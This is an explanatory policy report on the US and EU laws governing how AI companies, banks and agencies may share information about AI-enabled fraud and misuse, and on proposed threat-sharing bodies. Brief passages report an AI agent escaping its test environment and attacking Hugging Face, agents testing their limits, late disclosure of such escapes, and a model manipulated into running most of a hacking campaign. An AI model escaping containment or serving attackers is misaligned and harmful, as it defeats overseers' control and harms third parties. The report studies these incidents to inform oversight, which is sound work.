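A warning restricted to selected firms helps only if the law lets them receive the details and share their own in return. US law has separate rules for bank records, computer attacks and private messages. AI companies hold information that can fall under any of the three, and Congress wrote most of these rules before the companies existed.

### A fraud in preparation

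Suppose a reviewer at a voice-cloning service opens an account that the company's software has flagged. The user has cloned a bank manager's voice from a promotional video and typed a script in which the manager warns of a break-in at the bank. He has also pasted in the names and phone numbers of 60 of the bank's customers. The reviewer can't see whether he has called any of them.

An AI company can close the account of a user it suspects of a crime without anyone's permission, but the user could be on another service within the hour. Warning the police, the bank, a rival service or an industry sharing centre would do more good. No general US law requires the company to warn them, since the new state laws on AI incidents cover only disasters. It is harder to determine which of the four the company may legally tell, and how much it may share.

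### Messages and account records

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids some companies to disclose the contents of their customers' messages to anyone unless an exception applies. It is looser about account records, such as a user's name and payment details. A company may give those to other private firms, but it needs an exception or a legal order to give them to a government body. If the Act covers the voice-cloning service, these rules apply:

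| Recipient | The script and the list of customers | The user's name and payment details |
|---|---|---|
| Police | Only under an exception or a warrant | Only under an exception or a legal order |
| The bank | Only under an exception | Allowed |
| A rival service | Only under an exception | Allowed |
| An industry sharing centre | Only under an exception | Allowed |

The service could therefore name the user to the bank, or even to a competitor, more easily than to the police. Four exceptions might let it say more:

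- **Emergency.** A company may disclose messages and records to a government body if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury. OpenAI's test for going to the police about violence is similar. Losing one's savings does not meet it.
- **Consent.** The service's terms may warn that it reports suspected crime, and the company could argue that the user agreed to them. A court might want clearer consent than a clause few people read.
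- **Self-protection.** A company may disclose what it must to protect its own rights or property. That fits a user who steals access to the service better than one who plans to rob a bank's customers.
- **Accidental discovery.** A company may give the police messages that it came across inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime. A company that runs software to look for fraud would struggle to call the discovery inadvertent.

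Whether the Act covers conversations with an AI is unsettled. Congress wrote it for two kinds of service, one of which is electronic communication services, such as email, that let users send and receive messages. In 2005 a federal court in New York held that JetBlue's website was not such a service, although customers used it to send the airline their details. A chatbot user likewise writes to the company's machine rather than to another person.

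Remote computing services store or process data for the public, which sounds more like what an AI tool does. But the Act protects that data only if the company holds it solely to provide storage or processing and has no right to look at it for other purposes. Many AI companies reserve the right to train their models on consumers' chats, so the Act may not protect those chats, and the companies would then have more freedom to report users than if they had promised them more privacy. The Act may well protect the data of a business customer whose contract forbids training.

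The Federal Trade Commission can still act against a company outside the Act if it breaks its own privacy policy. State privacy laws may apply as well.

### The safe harbour for cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 could remove most of these obstacles. It lets companies share a "cyber threat indicator" with each other and with governments "notwithstanding any other provision of law" (U.S. Code, *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*). That phrase overrides the Stored Communications Act. If the script counts as an indicator, the service may send it to all four recipients.

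According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), a company that shares information under the Act can't be sued for doing so, and the antitrust laws don't apply to the exchange. The information is exempt from federal and state disclosure laws, and state and local governments may not use it to regulate the company. Recipients must respect lawful limits that the sender places on further use, which gives legal force to handling labels such as AMBER. A company that receives a cyber threat indicator has no duty to act on it, according to Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses*.

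To be protected from lawsuits when it shares information with the federal government, a company must also normally use Department of Homeland Security channels, such as Automated Indicator Sharing. An email sent directly to an FBI agent can be lawful but lack that protection.

Before sharing, a company must also remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat, either by reviewing each indicator or by running software. Under government guidance on the Act, for example, a company reporting a phishing email may share the sender's address but should normally leave out the names and addresses of the people the email targeted. By analogy, the voice-cloning service could pass on the user's identity and script but should cut the list of 60 customers. The bank needs that list most, because it could phone those customers the same day. The service could argue that the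 names are directly related to the threat because they identify the accounts in danger, but it would be taking a legal risk.

### Whether persuasion counts

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) lists what a cyber threat indicator may describe, including software flaws, ways of defeating a security control and the harm an incident has caused. It also covers tricking a legitimate user into defeating a control, so a call asking a help desk for a new password can qualify. Controls can be managerial or operational as well as technical, so a bank's rule that staff must call customers back would count. Whether a call using a manager's cloned voice qualifies depends largely on what the caller asks customers to do.

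| Purpose of the cloned voice | Does anyone get past a security control? | Is the script an indicator? |
|---|---|---|
| Get the customer to read out a login code | Yes, the criminal can then enter the account | Very probably |
| Pose as the customer and pass the bank's voice check | Yes | Very probably |
| Get the customer to ignore the bank's scam warning and pay | Arguably, if the warning counts as a control | Doubtful |
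| Get the customer to send money, with no warning in the way | No, the bank carries out its real customer's order | Probably not |

In the last two cases, the bank's records would be accurate because the customer did order the payment, so it would be hard to include them by arguing that the deception corrupted the information in the bank's systems. The company must also share for a "cybersecurity purpose", which means protecting an information system or the information on it, and protecting a pensioner's savings does not fit that definition.

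The definition of a threat also excludes any action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service". Cloning a manager's voice without permission may be only such a violation until the user makes a call with the cloned voice. So a cautious lawyer might let the voice-cloning service share a script that asks for login codes but not one that asks for money, although customers could lose the same amount to either.

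### Two lapses and a third deadline

The safe harbour has also lapsed twice. The dates of the lapses come from Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), which took them from CISA's guidance, and from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026).

| Period | Status of the 2015 Act |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force for its original ten years |
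| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under a short extension |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force under a spending law |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under a stopgap, Public Law 119-103 |

On 8 December the House introduced another stopgap that would fund the government until 19 March 2027 and extend the Act again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

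Sharing remains legal after a lapse, but companies lose the special protections and have to fall back on older laws such as the Stored Communications Act. A former senior CISA official said in MeriTalk's *Shutdown leaves cyber info sharing in legal limbo, experts warn* that information already shared would stay protected. Anyone with a new indicator would first have to ask the company's lawyers about the risks.

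The Congressional Research Service warned that without the Act companies may share less and the market for some security services may collapse. So far, however, Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, has not seen "too much change", according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He thought the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. Six weeks without the Act is a short test, and companies may have expected Congress to renew it. But many participants had left Automated Indicator Sharing while the Act was still in force, so legal protection alone does not keep firms sharing.

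### Who wants the Act renewed, and on what terms

Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long renewal. He wants an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, which he told Roll Call would include "sending the FBI to Twitter headquarters". He mainly objects to the agency CISA, which under President Biden tried to influence how platforms handled posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The Biden administration denied that this work restricted free speech.

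Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses Paul of confusing the Act with the agency with the same initials. Peters is right that the Act deals with threat indicators and does not authorise officials to ask for the removal of posts. Still, Paul's worry is relevant to any regular exchange between government and AI companies, because officials who meet a company every week about fraud could use the same meetings to complain about lawful speech.

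On 1 November, 35 business groups led by the Business Roundtable asked Congress to include a ten-year renewal of the Act in the annual defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). They argued that AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws at machine speed, and that defenders need legal certainty to share information fast enough to keep up. The House version of the defence bill includes a renewal to 2035, but the Senate version does not. Trump administration officials also want a straightforward renewal. Peters has proposed one bill that would simply extend the Act to 2035 and another that would also have protected companies for what they shared during the first lapse.

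The politics may change in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate. Matishak expects Maggie Hassan, who co-sponsored Peters's simple extension, to lead the committee.

A simple extension would help against software flaws, which the business groups wrote about, but the voice-cloning service would still have the same doubt about its script. Daniel favours renewing the Act unchanged for a few years, then updating it. He believes the current definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but he would add distillation attacks, for example, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act does not specifically address AI and that Congress could widen the definitions.

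For *AI and Cybersecurity*, published on 20 November 2026, GAO reviewed the literature and held a meeting of several days with experts from government, industry and universities. Several of the experts named insufficient data sharing and fragmented regulation as key challenges. According to Bureaucracy Times, experts told GAO that uncertainty about liability was a main reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools, and that a law older than generative AI makes AI-specific threats hard to report. Better threat sharing is one of the report's 16 policy options, which GAO does not present as recommendations. The evidence is expert opinion, so it doesn't show how many useful warnings companies have withheld.

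GAO's report also describes a February 2026 attack in which someone with little skill used several commercial AI services to exploit weak passwords. Each provider may have seen only part of the activity, which is a reason to let AI providers share information with each other.

### What a bank may say in return

If the service does warn the bank, different laws govern the bank's reply. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects banks that ask each other about customers, but it covers only financial institutions that must run an anti-money-laundering programme, and their associations. It does not cover AI companies, because Congress limited the protection to institutions that already had a legal duty to look for laundering and a supervisor to inspect how they handled the information.

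So the bank may talk to the service, but without that protection. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, the privacy law for banks, lets them disclose customer information to prevent fraud. Under that exception, the bank could tell the service that a caller with the manager's voice reached four customers that morning. Its lawyers would still have to decide how much detail the exception allows.

Federal rules forbid a bank to disclose a suspicious activity report (SAR) or anything that would reveal that one exists. Secrecy keeps suspects from learning that investigators may be watching, protects bank staff from retaliation, and spares innocent customers the stigma of a mistaken suspicion. An unauthorised disclosure can bring a fine of up to $250,000 and up to five years in prison.

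The confidentiality rule for suspicious activity reports (SARs) does not cover the facts behind a report. The bank may share the recording, the caller's number and the receiving account, as long as it doesn't mention the SAR. If the service asks whether its tip led to a SAR, the bank must always refuse to answer. If the bank said no when it had not filed one, a refusal would reveal that it had. The service therefore can't learn from the bank whether its warnings lead to reports worth making.

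### When a company's search becomes the government's

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. If a company searches its users' accounts for its own reasons and gives the police what it finds, the police may normally look at the same material without a warrant. The Amendment also covers a company's search if the company acts as the government's agent. To decide whether it did, courts consider factors such as whether officials knew of and accepted the search, and whether the company meant to help the police or to protect its own business.

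In *United States v. Ackerman*, AOL's software matched one image attached to a customer's email to a known image of child abuse. AOL sent the email and all four attachments to NCMEC, the US centre that collects reports of such images, where an analyst opened everything. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that this search needed a warrant or some other justification, because NCMEC was a government body or agent and its analyst had gone further than AOL, which had opened nothing. In 2020 the same court let the evidence stand because the people involved had acted in good faith.

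Federal appeals courts disagree about what investigators may open after a match of this kind. Two have held that a match with a known image makes the content so certain that viewing it reveals nothing new. Another held in *United States v. Wilson* (2021) that the government needed a warrant to view images that no Google employee had viewed. A classifier's prediction that a script is fraudulent is much less certain than such a match. The voice-cloning service would do better to have an employee read the script before sending it to the police, so that they see only what a private person has already seen.

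The more closely the government guides a company's search, the more likely the company is to count as a government agent, which brings the search under the Fourth Amendment. An alert that lists general red flags for voice-cloning fraud probably leaves the decision to search with the company. If an FBI agent asks the company to watch one user, the company is probably acting as a government agent. Rules that encourage searches without requiring them fall between these two cases. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests by private railways, including some that federal rules authorised but did not require, because the government had removed legal barriers to the tests and made plain that it wanted the results.

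The law on child abuse images deals with this by requiring companies to report what they find but not to look for it. Congress could do the same for AI-enabled fraud. The Congressional Research Service mentions the possibility of requiring some companies, such as cloud providers, to share the threats they know about. A duty to search would probably catch more fraudsters, but it would also give defendants a stronger argument for excluding the evidence at trial.

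### Talking to competitors

US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. Two companies that warn each other about a fraudster run little antitrust risk, and the federal antitrust authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise concerns. The risk rises when rivals agree to turn the same person away, which a court may see as a boycott. Grosso also told Security Magazine that a firm that reports something damaging about a competitor may be accused of trying to injure the competitor's business.

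The 2015 Act exempts exchanges of indicators from antitrust law, but it does not permit boycotts or the exchange of customer lists. So the voice-cloning service could send a rival the script and the account behind it, if the script is an indicator. A shared register of banned users would do more to stop people from moving between services, but it comes closer to what the Act does not permit.

Companies also lost protection for what they say in meetings. The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) used to let industry and government discuss threats without antitrust or regulatory exposure. The Department of Homeland Security dismantled it and 15 months later, in 2026, set up a successor, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). According to Health-ISAC, the filing that established ANCHOR-CI omits the liability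 protections. The 2015 Act may still protect an indicator that a company shares there, but it is unlikely to protect a candid conversation about why a bank's staff keep believing cloned voices, the kind of conversation executives valued in the old council.

### The European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to every European company that handles personal data, such as a voice-cloning service, and requires a legal basis for each disclosure. Preventing fraud counts as a legitimate interest, as does reporting a possible crime to the authorities, according to the regulation's preamble. The service must still weigh this interest against the user's rights and disclose no more than necessary.

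European law makes it harder for companies to share information about suspected criminals with a bank or a competitor than with the police. The GDPR allows companies to process data on criminal offences only under official control or where EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. A private list of suspected fraudsters that several AI companies share could break this rule, even if every name on it were correct. The US rule for account records is the reverse, making it easier to tell a competitor than the police.

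For banks, Article 75 of the EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation will create a clearer route from July 2027. It allows partnerships in which banks and other firms with duties against money laundering can exchange details of customers and transactions, and public authorities can take part. The members may also share suspicions, which US banks can do only in part because of SAR secrecy. The safeguards are stricter than in section 314(b):

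- Members must assess the effects on data protection, and their supervisors must check the arrangements, before any exchange begins.
- They may share only what is strictly necessary and must record each exchange.
- A bank must make its own assessment before it acts against a customer on information from another member.

AI providers don't have these duties, so they can't join as ordinary members. Europe's channel for banks is broader than the American one, but it also excludes the voice-cloning service.

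### The case for wider sharing

The user's plan is easiest to stop before the first call, when only the service knows of it because the bank has nothing to detect and the 60 customers have no reason to complain. CNAS, a Washington think tank, makes a similar argument about espionage (2026). In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its model into carrying out 80 to 90 percent of a hacking campaign. Because Anthropic found the attack through its own monitoring, CNAS wants AI companies included in regular information-sharing arrangements.

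A warning can also protect customers at every bank the offender might try next, whereas closing his account delays him by an hour. Fear of lawsuits makes such warnings less likely, because the company that shares bears the legal risk while others get most of the benefit. Grosso predicted that many firms "simply won't bother" without legal protection.

The 2015 Act's record also counts in its favour. Recent reviews by inspectors general have found no case of personal information shared in violation of the Act, though opponents worried in 2015 about how much access the government would gain to Americans' data, according to MeriTalk. GAO found in 2023 that all seven agencies it reviewed had developed the procedures the law required. But those reviews examine federal agencies, so they reveal little about what companies send one another.

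### The case against

Privacy advocates can point to the harm that mistakes do to innocent users. A film student could type the same script as a fraudster. If the service wrongly suspends her account, it can restore it. But once it has reported her to a sharing centre, dozens of banks may hold her name, and some may refuse her an account or close one. Suppose the service reports 1,000 users and is right about 900. If each of the other 100 has accounts at two banks that receive the warning, 200 accounts come under suspicion, and no bank has seen the original chat.

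Someone wronged by this sharing may never find out why. Banks can't discuss the SARs they file, companies have no general duty to tell people that they have shared an indicator, and the disclosure exemption keeps journalists from finding the indicator in public records. The safe harbour also bars the person from suing over sharing that complied with the Act, even if it harmed them.

Wider sharing could also let the government obtain private conversations without the warrant that police would normally need. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and legal trouble, and a company that searches for fraud has to examine everyone's messages. If companies may volunteer whatever looks criminal, officials have less need for a warrant and can encourage companies to volunteer more. The Fourth Amendment protects against this only when a court decides that the company was acting for the government.

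The 2015 Act also lets the federal government use indicators to prosecute some crimes other than hacking, including identity fraud. A definition wide enough to cover every fraud by persuasion would bring in far more ordinary conversation than one limited to computer attacks, because the evidence of such fraud is what people say to each other.

Finally, police can already order a company to preserve an account while they apply for a warrant. The service can also publish the method, including the fake break-in story and the request for a login code, without naming anyone. That protects many customers with little loss of privacy, but the warning would come too late for the 60 if the user starts calling that afternoon.

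The privacy argument is much stronger for the user than for those 60 customers. A wrong report can harm him, so it makes sense to require that a person read the evidence, that the service be able to correct mistakes, and that a bank make its own checks before it acts, as Article 75 requires. The customers would almost certainly want their bank to know that a criminal has their phone numbers. A narrow permission to send intended victims' names to their own bank, only so the bank can warn them, would help them without exposing anyone's chats. The removal duty in the 2015 Act now discourages companies from sending those names.

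## Whether such a loop could work for AI misuse

Better law would remove only one of the obstacles to a loop for AI misuse. Even if AI providers, banks and agencies could share information freely, someone would still have to notice the misuse, and the warning would have to arrive before the offenders moved on.

### The argument in five premises

The case for a loop rests on five claims:

1. Some private party can see the misuse.
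2. The misuse recurs often enough to form a pattern.
3. The pattern lasts longer than the delay between the first cases and the alert.
4. The firms that receive the alert can act on it.
5. The law lets the information move from those who have it to those who need it.

If all five hold for some kind of misuse, an alert should reach people who can use it in time. If one fails, the others can't make up for it. This also depends on somebody having the staff to compare the reports, which is doubtful at CISA after it lost almost a third of its workforce.

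Whether anyone sees the misuse depends partly on where the offender runs the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and a person who runs one on a private computer leaves no record with any provider. Careful criminals have good reason to do this, so providers' records probably overrepresent careless ones, and firms relying on alerts based on those records would learn to catch amateurs. This is a serious objection to a loop that starts with AI providers. It is a weaker objection to one that starts with the targets, because a bank still receives the forged driver's licence whichever model produced it.

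AI also makes it easy to vary messages. A scammer who used to send one letter to 10,000 people can have a chatbot write 10,000 different letters, and analysts who compare them may find nothing in common. But offenders still have to make money, and their ways of doing so vary less. The fake dating apps sent millions of different messages, yet they all made money by selling coins to people who wanted to keep chatting.

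The available figures favor the critics on whether misuse patterns last long enough for alerts to be useful. FinCEN's trend analyses typically appear 10 to 11 months after their data end, while the length of the software tasks AI models can complete doubles in under four months. Defenders of the loop have to show that alerts can come out faster or that some patterns outlast the tools. Some evidence supports each claim, but it varies with the kind of misuse.

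The claim that recipients can act has the least evidence. The alerts on mail theft and cryptocurrency scams changed what banks reported, but no published figures show that banks stopped more payments as a result. A similar loop for AI misuse would therefore copy a system whose effect on crime nobody has measured.

The main legal objection is that the law deliberately blocks some sharing to protect private conversations, and weakening that protection could do more harm than the fraud it prevented. However, analysts can describe a method without naming anyone, as AI providers do in their public threat reports. The law mostly hinders the sharing of identities, such as the list of 60 customers that the voice-cloning service could not safely send to their bank.

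### AI-made identity documents

Banks receive the forged documents, see many of them, and must by law report their suspicions. But the loop also needs warning signs to stay useful until an alert goes out, and this is the first condition to fail. The deepfake alert came 10 to 22 months after reports began to rise, and by then a visible flaw in one generator's pictures had probably stopped being useful for spotting fakes.

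The failure affects only part of the alert, because the signs in account activity stay useful longer. FinCEN could keep publishing those signs and share information about image flaws through a faster, restricted channel with the companies that check documents for banks.

The law would become the main problem if the loop also included the AI provider. The existing system does not notify an image service when a bank rejects one of its pictures, and there is no safe harbour designed for a bank that wants to do so.

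### AI-assisted break-ins

The FBI already runs something close to a fast loop for AI misuse. On 13 November 2026 it published a description of ARTEX, an automated network-testing tool that attackers have used for real break-ins. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) added new signs and advice on 5 December, drawing on reports from victims and the FBI's own investigations. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.) The FBI dates the attacks to October or earlier, so its first alert may have come only a few weeks after the earliest ones. The update followed 22 days later, whereas FinCEN took three years to follow up its first alert on cryptocurrency scams.

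The update lists about 100 internet addresses, along with signs that software can check for, including the word "artex" in the label a program sends to identify itself to a website. Other signs are behaviors of an AI agent, which makes decisions faster than a person could, rewrites a failed request at once and uses passwords it has only just found.

An attacker can delete the word "artex" in seconds, and the FBI warned that attackers may change these labels after a first scan. It also told firms to check the addresses before blocking them, because a cloud company may since have reassigned an address to a harmless customer. Speed is harder to hide, because an attacker who slows the software down to a human pace loses much of the benefit of using it.

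The weakest premise is therefore that organisations can act on the warnings. The FBI advised them to have their systems cancel stolen passwords and isolate affected machines automatically, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards. It also recommended automated testing of networks and short-lived credentials for software. A large bank can do all this, but a town where one person looks after the computers probably can't, and a warning that somebody has to read and apply by hand will often come too late.

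Some warnings are easier to act on. In August 2026, federal agencies warned of hackers who used AI-generated scripts, disguised as ordinary monitoring tools, to probe the Siemens controllers that run pumps and other industrial equipment (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). The hackers searched for controllers they could reach from the internet, so an operator who takes a controller off the internet is safer from them, even without knowing anything about AI.

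### Sexual images of real people

Suppose a man uploads a photo of a colleague to a service that uses AI to make a nude picture of her, and then posts the result. The service exists for this purpose, so it won't report its customer. He could also have used an open-weight model and needed no service. The platform where he posts the picture can recognise it as sexual but can't tell from the picture alone whether it is genuine or whether she agreed to it. She knows both, but she may be the last to find out that the picture exists. So the first premise to fail is that a private party can see the misuse. At best, it holds only once the harm has happened.

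A typology also doesn't meet her main need, which is to get the copies removed. Under the US Take It Down Act of 2025, platforms must remove an intimate image, including one made with AI, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. StopNCII, run by a British charity, lets adults create a hash of an image on their own device. Participating companies then look for matches, and the image never leaves the device. This is a small loop of indicators, in which one report can protect the victim on several platforms. The offender can get round it by generating a new picture from the same photo.

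Typologies could do more against the businesses that make these images. App stores, payment processors and hosting companies could refuse to deal with an undressing service if somebody gave them its brand names, domains and accounts, as Anthropic did for Apple and Google with the dating apps. But nobody seems to have the job of collecting that information. A subscription to an image app doesn't look like money laundering to a bank, and the offender doesn't attack a computer, so CISA has no reason to step in. AI companies must report abuse images of children to NCMEC, but there is no equivalent centre for adults.

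### Help with biological weapons

AI providers can see attempts on their own services to get help with biological weapons, and a company that makes DNA to order could refuse a suspicious customer if warned. The first obstacle to a loop is that cases seldom recur. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) notes that known cases of biological misuse are rare and that government and industry have no established way to share information about them. Hersman also cites a 2025 benchmark on which AI models outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, though the benchmark measured knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon.

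A simple calculation shows how rarity limits a loop. Suppose, purely for illustration, that five AI companies together face an average of two serious attempts a year, arriving at random and spread evenly among them. If a company or group expects *m* attempts a year, its chance of seeing at least two is

1 − *e*^(−*m*) × (1 + *m*).

For one company *m* is 0.4, and for all five together it is 2.

| In one year | One company alone | All five together |
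|---|---|---|
| At least two attempts | 6% | 59% |
| At least five attempts | Almost none | 5% |

Pooling the reports makes it about ten times as likely that an analyst has two cases to compare, which is an argument for a shared centre. But the centre would rarely have five cases in a year, and two may resemble each other by chance. Analysts would also have to separate serious attempts from questions asked by students, novelists and vaccine researchers.

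This kind of loop depends on crimes that have already happened. FinCEN could describe check fraud because thieves had succeeded many thousands of times, and none of those thefts was a disaster. One successful attack with a biological weapon could be, so a single credible attempt has to go straight to police or intelligence agencies, who can investigate the person behind it without waiting for a typology.

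Public alerts would also carry a special danger for biological misuse, because a published list of red flags might reveal which step defeated earlier attempts, whereas a forger learns little from a description of forgery. The law is almost as serious an obstacle. Hersman warns that export control rules, which restrict the spread of weapons-related information, can expose a company to civil and criminal penalties for passing on its findings, so staying quiet is safer.

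Information could still usefully flow from government to companies. Even if private reports show no pattern, intelligence agencies may know from other sources which groups want which materials, and a company could adjust its safeguards to watch for them.

### The AI-ISAC

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called on the Department of Homeland Security to create and run an AI-ISAC, a centre that would share "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical industries. The Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the national cyber director's staff at the White House were to help set it up. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology, as all existing ones serve an industry or another defined group.

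AI companies would probably use the centre to share information on threats and to brief the government, which could then warn other businesses about AI-written phishing, self-directing malware or flaws in models. That would help with AI-assisted break-ins but do little about the colleague's photo or the bank's forged licence.

In February 2026 CISA's Nick Andersen described the plan as a "pre-decisional memo" with several options still open, Nextgov reported. Andersen, who has since become acting director, wanted to get the design right so that the industry would not later form a parallel group. There seems to have been no announcement since that the centre has opened.

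### Hersman's fusion centre

Hersman, a researcher at the think tank GovAI and a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, wants an AI Threat Fusion Center where AI companies and intelligence agencies share classified information. Companies would contribute patterns of suspicious behaviour, high-risk prompts and outputs, findings about what their models can do, and evidence of foreign misuse. In return they would get threat intelligence and help judging which risks are realistic. The centre would also test models in classified conditions, starting with biological risks and adding other subjects later.

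Hersman proposes strict limits to win the companies' trust. The government could not use shared data to punish a company, and the centre would do no policing or foreign spying. Companies would help run it and have legal protection when they acted in good faith. They would not hand over identifiable user logs.

The limit on user logs is poorly suited to the biological case. Someone refused by one provider may try another, and the clearest warning sign might be that the same person had approached four companies in a month. The centre would struggle to notice this without identifying details. Each company could still report the person to the police separately, but could describe only what it had seen itself.

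Secrecy would also limit who could use the centre's findings. Hersman expects security clearances to remain slow and open only to US citizens, which would leave few cleared experts. Others would receive versions with the most sensitive details removed. An engineer who builds a company's safeguards might know what to block but not why.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On 4 August 2026, six months after Andersen spoke of avoiding a parallel group, an industry alliance proposed one, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). The Open Secure AI Alliance, which made the proposal, has more than 120 member organisations and is associated with the chipmaker Nvidia. Organisations would confidentially report security incidents and near misses involving AI systems. Reviewers would examine all the contributing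 factors, including the model, its safeguards and the people running it, and SAFE could then publish tests, detection rules and advice for everyone. Under the draft, no single company would control SAFE.

Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, told Muncaster that near misses would be the most valuable reports, because nobody publishes cases where an AI agent tests a boundary and fails. Krell also argued that the usual system for reporting software flaws doesn't suit agents, since there is often no patch that would fix their bad behaviour and no signature that would detect it.

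The plan mostly concerns AI systems that go wrong. In July 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A scammer whose chatbot does what he asks may never cause an incident that an organisation would report. SAFE could help firms protect their own AI tools from hijacking, but it offers little help with most of the misuse that victims report to the FBI.

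### The White House task force

President Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, in October 2026. It is meant to coordinate the government's dealings with critical industries, AI firms and civil society groups, according to Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI.

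At a meeting on 12 November, members of Trump's AI task force discussed how to encourage critical industries, such as banking, energy and emergency services, to report AI-powered attacks and the weaknesses behind them without fear of legal consequences. This account comes from an administration spokesperson in a Reuters report, published by The Express Tribune as *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). The members did not adopt any of the options they discussed, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

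Emil Michael, a defence official and vice chair of the task force, described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, he is responsible for a reporting system that would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and successful attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Such warnings have often been slow. Reuters reported that AI companies disclosed several escapes by their agents weeks or months afterwards, in some cases only after outside researchers had found them.

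CISA, which receives most voluntary reports of attacks, has no visible part in the White House's AI task force. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that, according to experts, the group could stumble in its work with critical industries without the agency.

### How the designs compare

| | AI-ISAC | AI Threat Fusion Center | SAFE | Task force's options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
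| What it would collect | Threats to AI systems and attacks that use them | Signs of high-risk misuse, starting with biology | AI security incidents and near misses | AI-powered attacks, and developers' safety incidents |
| From whom | AI companies and critical industries | Leading AI companies and intelligence agencies | Organisations that build or run AI systems | Critical industries and AI developers |
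| For whom | Members and government | Cleared staff on both sides | Anyone who runs AI systems | Government first |
| Reporting | Voluntary | Voluntary, with legal protection | Voluntary | Undecided, with encouragement so far |
| Body | New ISAC | New public-private centre | New private exchange | Undecided |
| Alerts | Probably to members first | Classified, with edited versions | Public guidance from confidential reports | Undecided |

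None of these designs is yet backed by a legal duty to report. The task force's leaders told AI companies in October that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. Voluntary reporting has the same weakness as AI providers' threat reports, because companies choose what to disclose. The EU requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable models. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the attack on Hugging Face, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

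A broad duty to report would bring back the crying-wolf problem, because a company that feared a fine would report every odd conversation about viruses. A duty limited to confirmed break-ins, or attempts that an expert reviewer judged serious, would give companies less reason to over-report.

Restricted alerts suit biological misuse, because a few companies run the most capable hosted models and publishing the alerts could help an attacker. They suit forged documents and break-ins much less, because any bank or water company may be the next target. SAFE's combination of confidential reports and public advice would work better there. FinCEN already works in much the same way.

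### The case for using existing bodies

Some of this work may not need a new organisation. Andersen was wary of creating a centre that duplicated existing private groups. FinCEN described AI-assisted student aid fraud in an ordinary alert, and the FBI described ARTEX within weeks through its normal reporting channels. Adding a field to the suspicious activity report (SAR) where banks explain why they suspect AI would cost far less than a new centre.

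Gold Eagle, a White House initiative announced on 14 July 2026, also builds on existing channels. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon run it with companies that take part voluntarily, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). It collects software flaws found by AI, checks them, removes duplicates and passes them on through the platform CISA already used for disclosing flaws. Companies should still report live attacks through the usual channels, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's guide *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

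Other proposals would extend existing arrangements. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends that government and industry design a breach-tracking system that helps identify similar attacks. Johnson (2026) reported in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, wants the government to make AI the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector, with CISA in charge of its security. AI companies would then qualify for threat intelligence and help with incidents, often free of charge. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, predicted that departments would fight over who would lead.

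Hersman argues that existing bodies lack the legal authority, classified computer systems and cleared staff to handle the most dangerous cases. This is convincing for biological weapons, which no existing loop could handle, but much less so for forged documents and break-ins. FinCEN, the FBI and CISA already have channels for those, and more analysts would probably help more than another institution. Existing bodies offer little to adults depicted in AI-made sexual images, and none of the four new designs would fill that gap.

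### Who is left out

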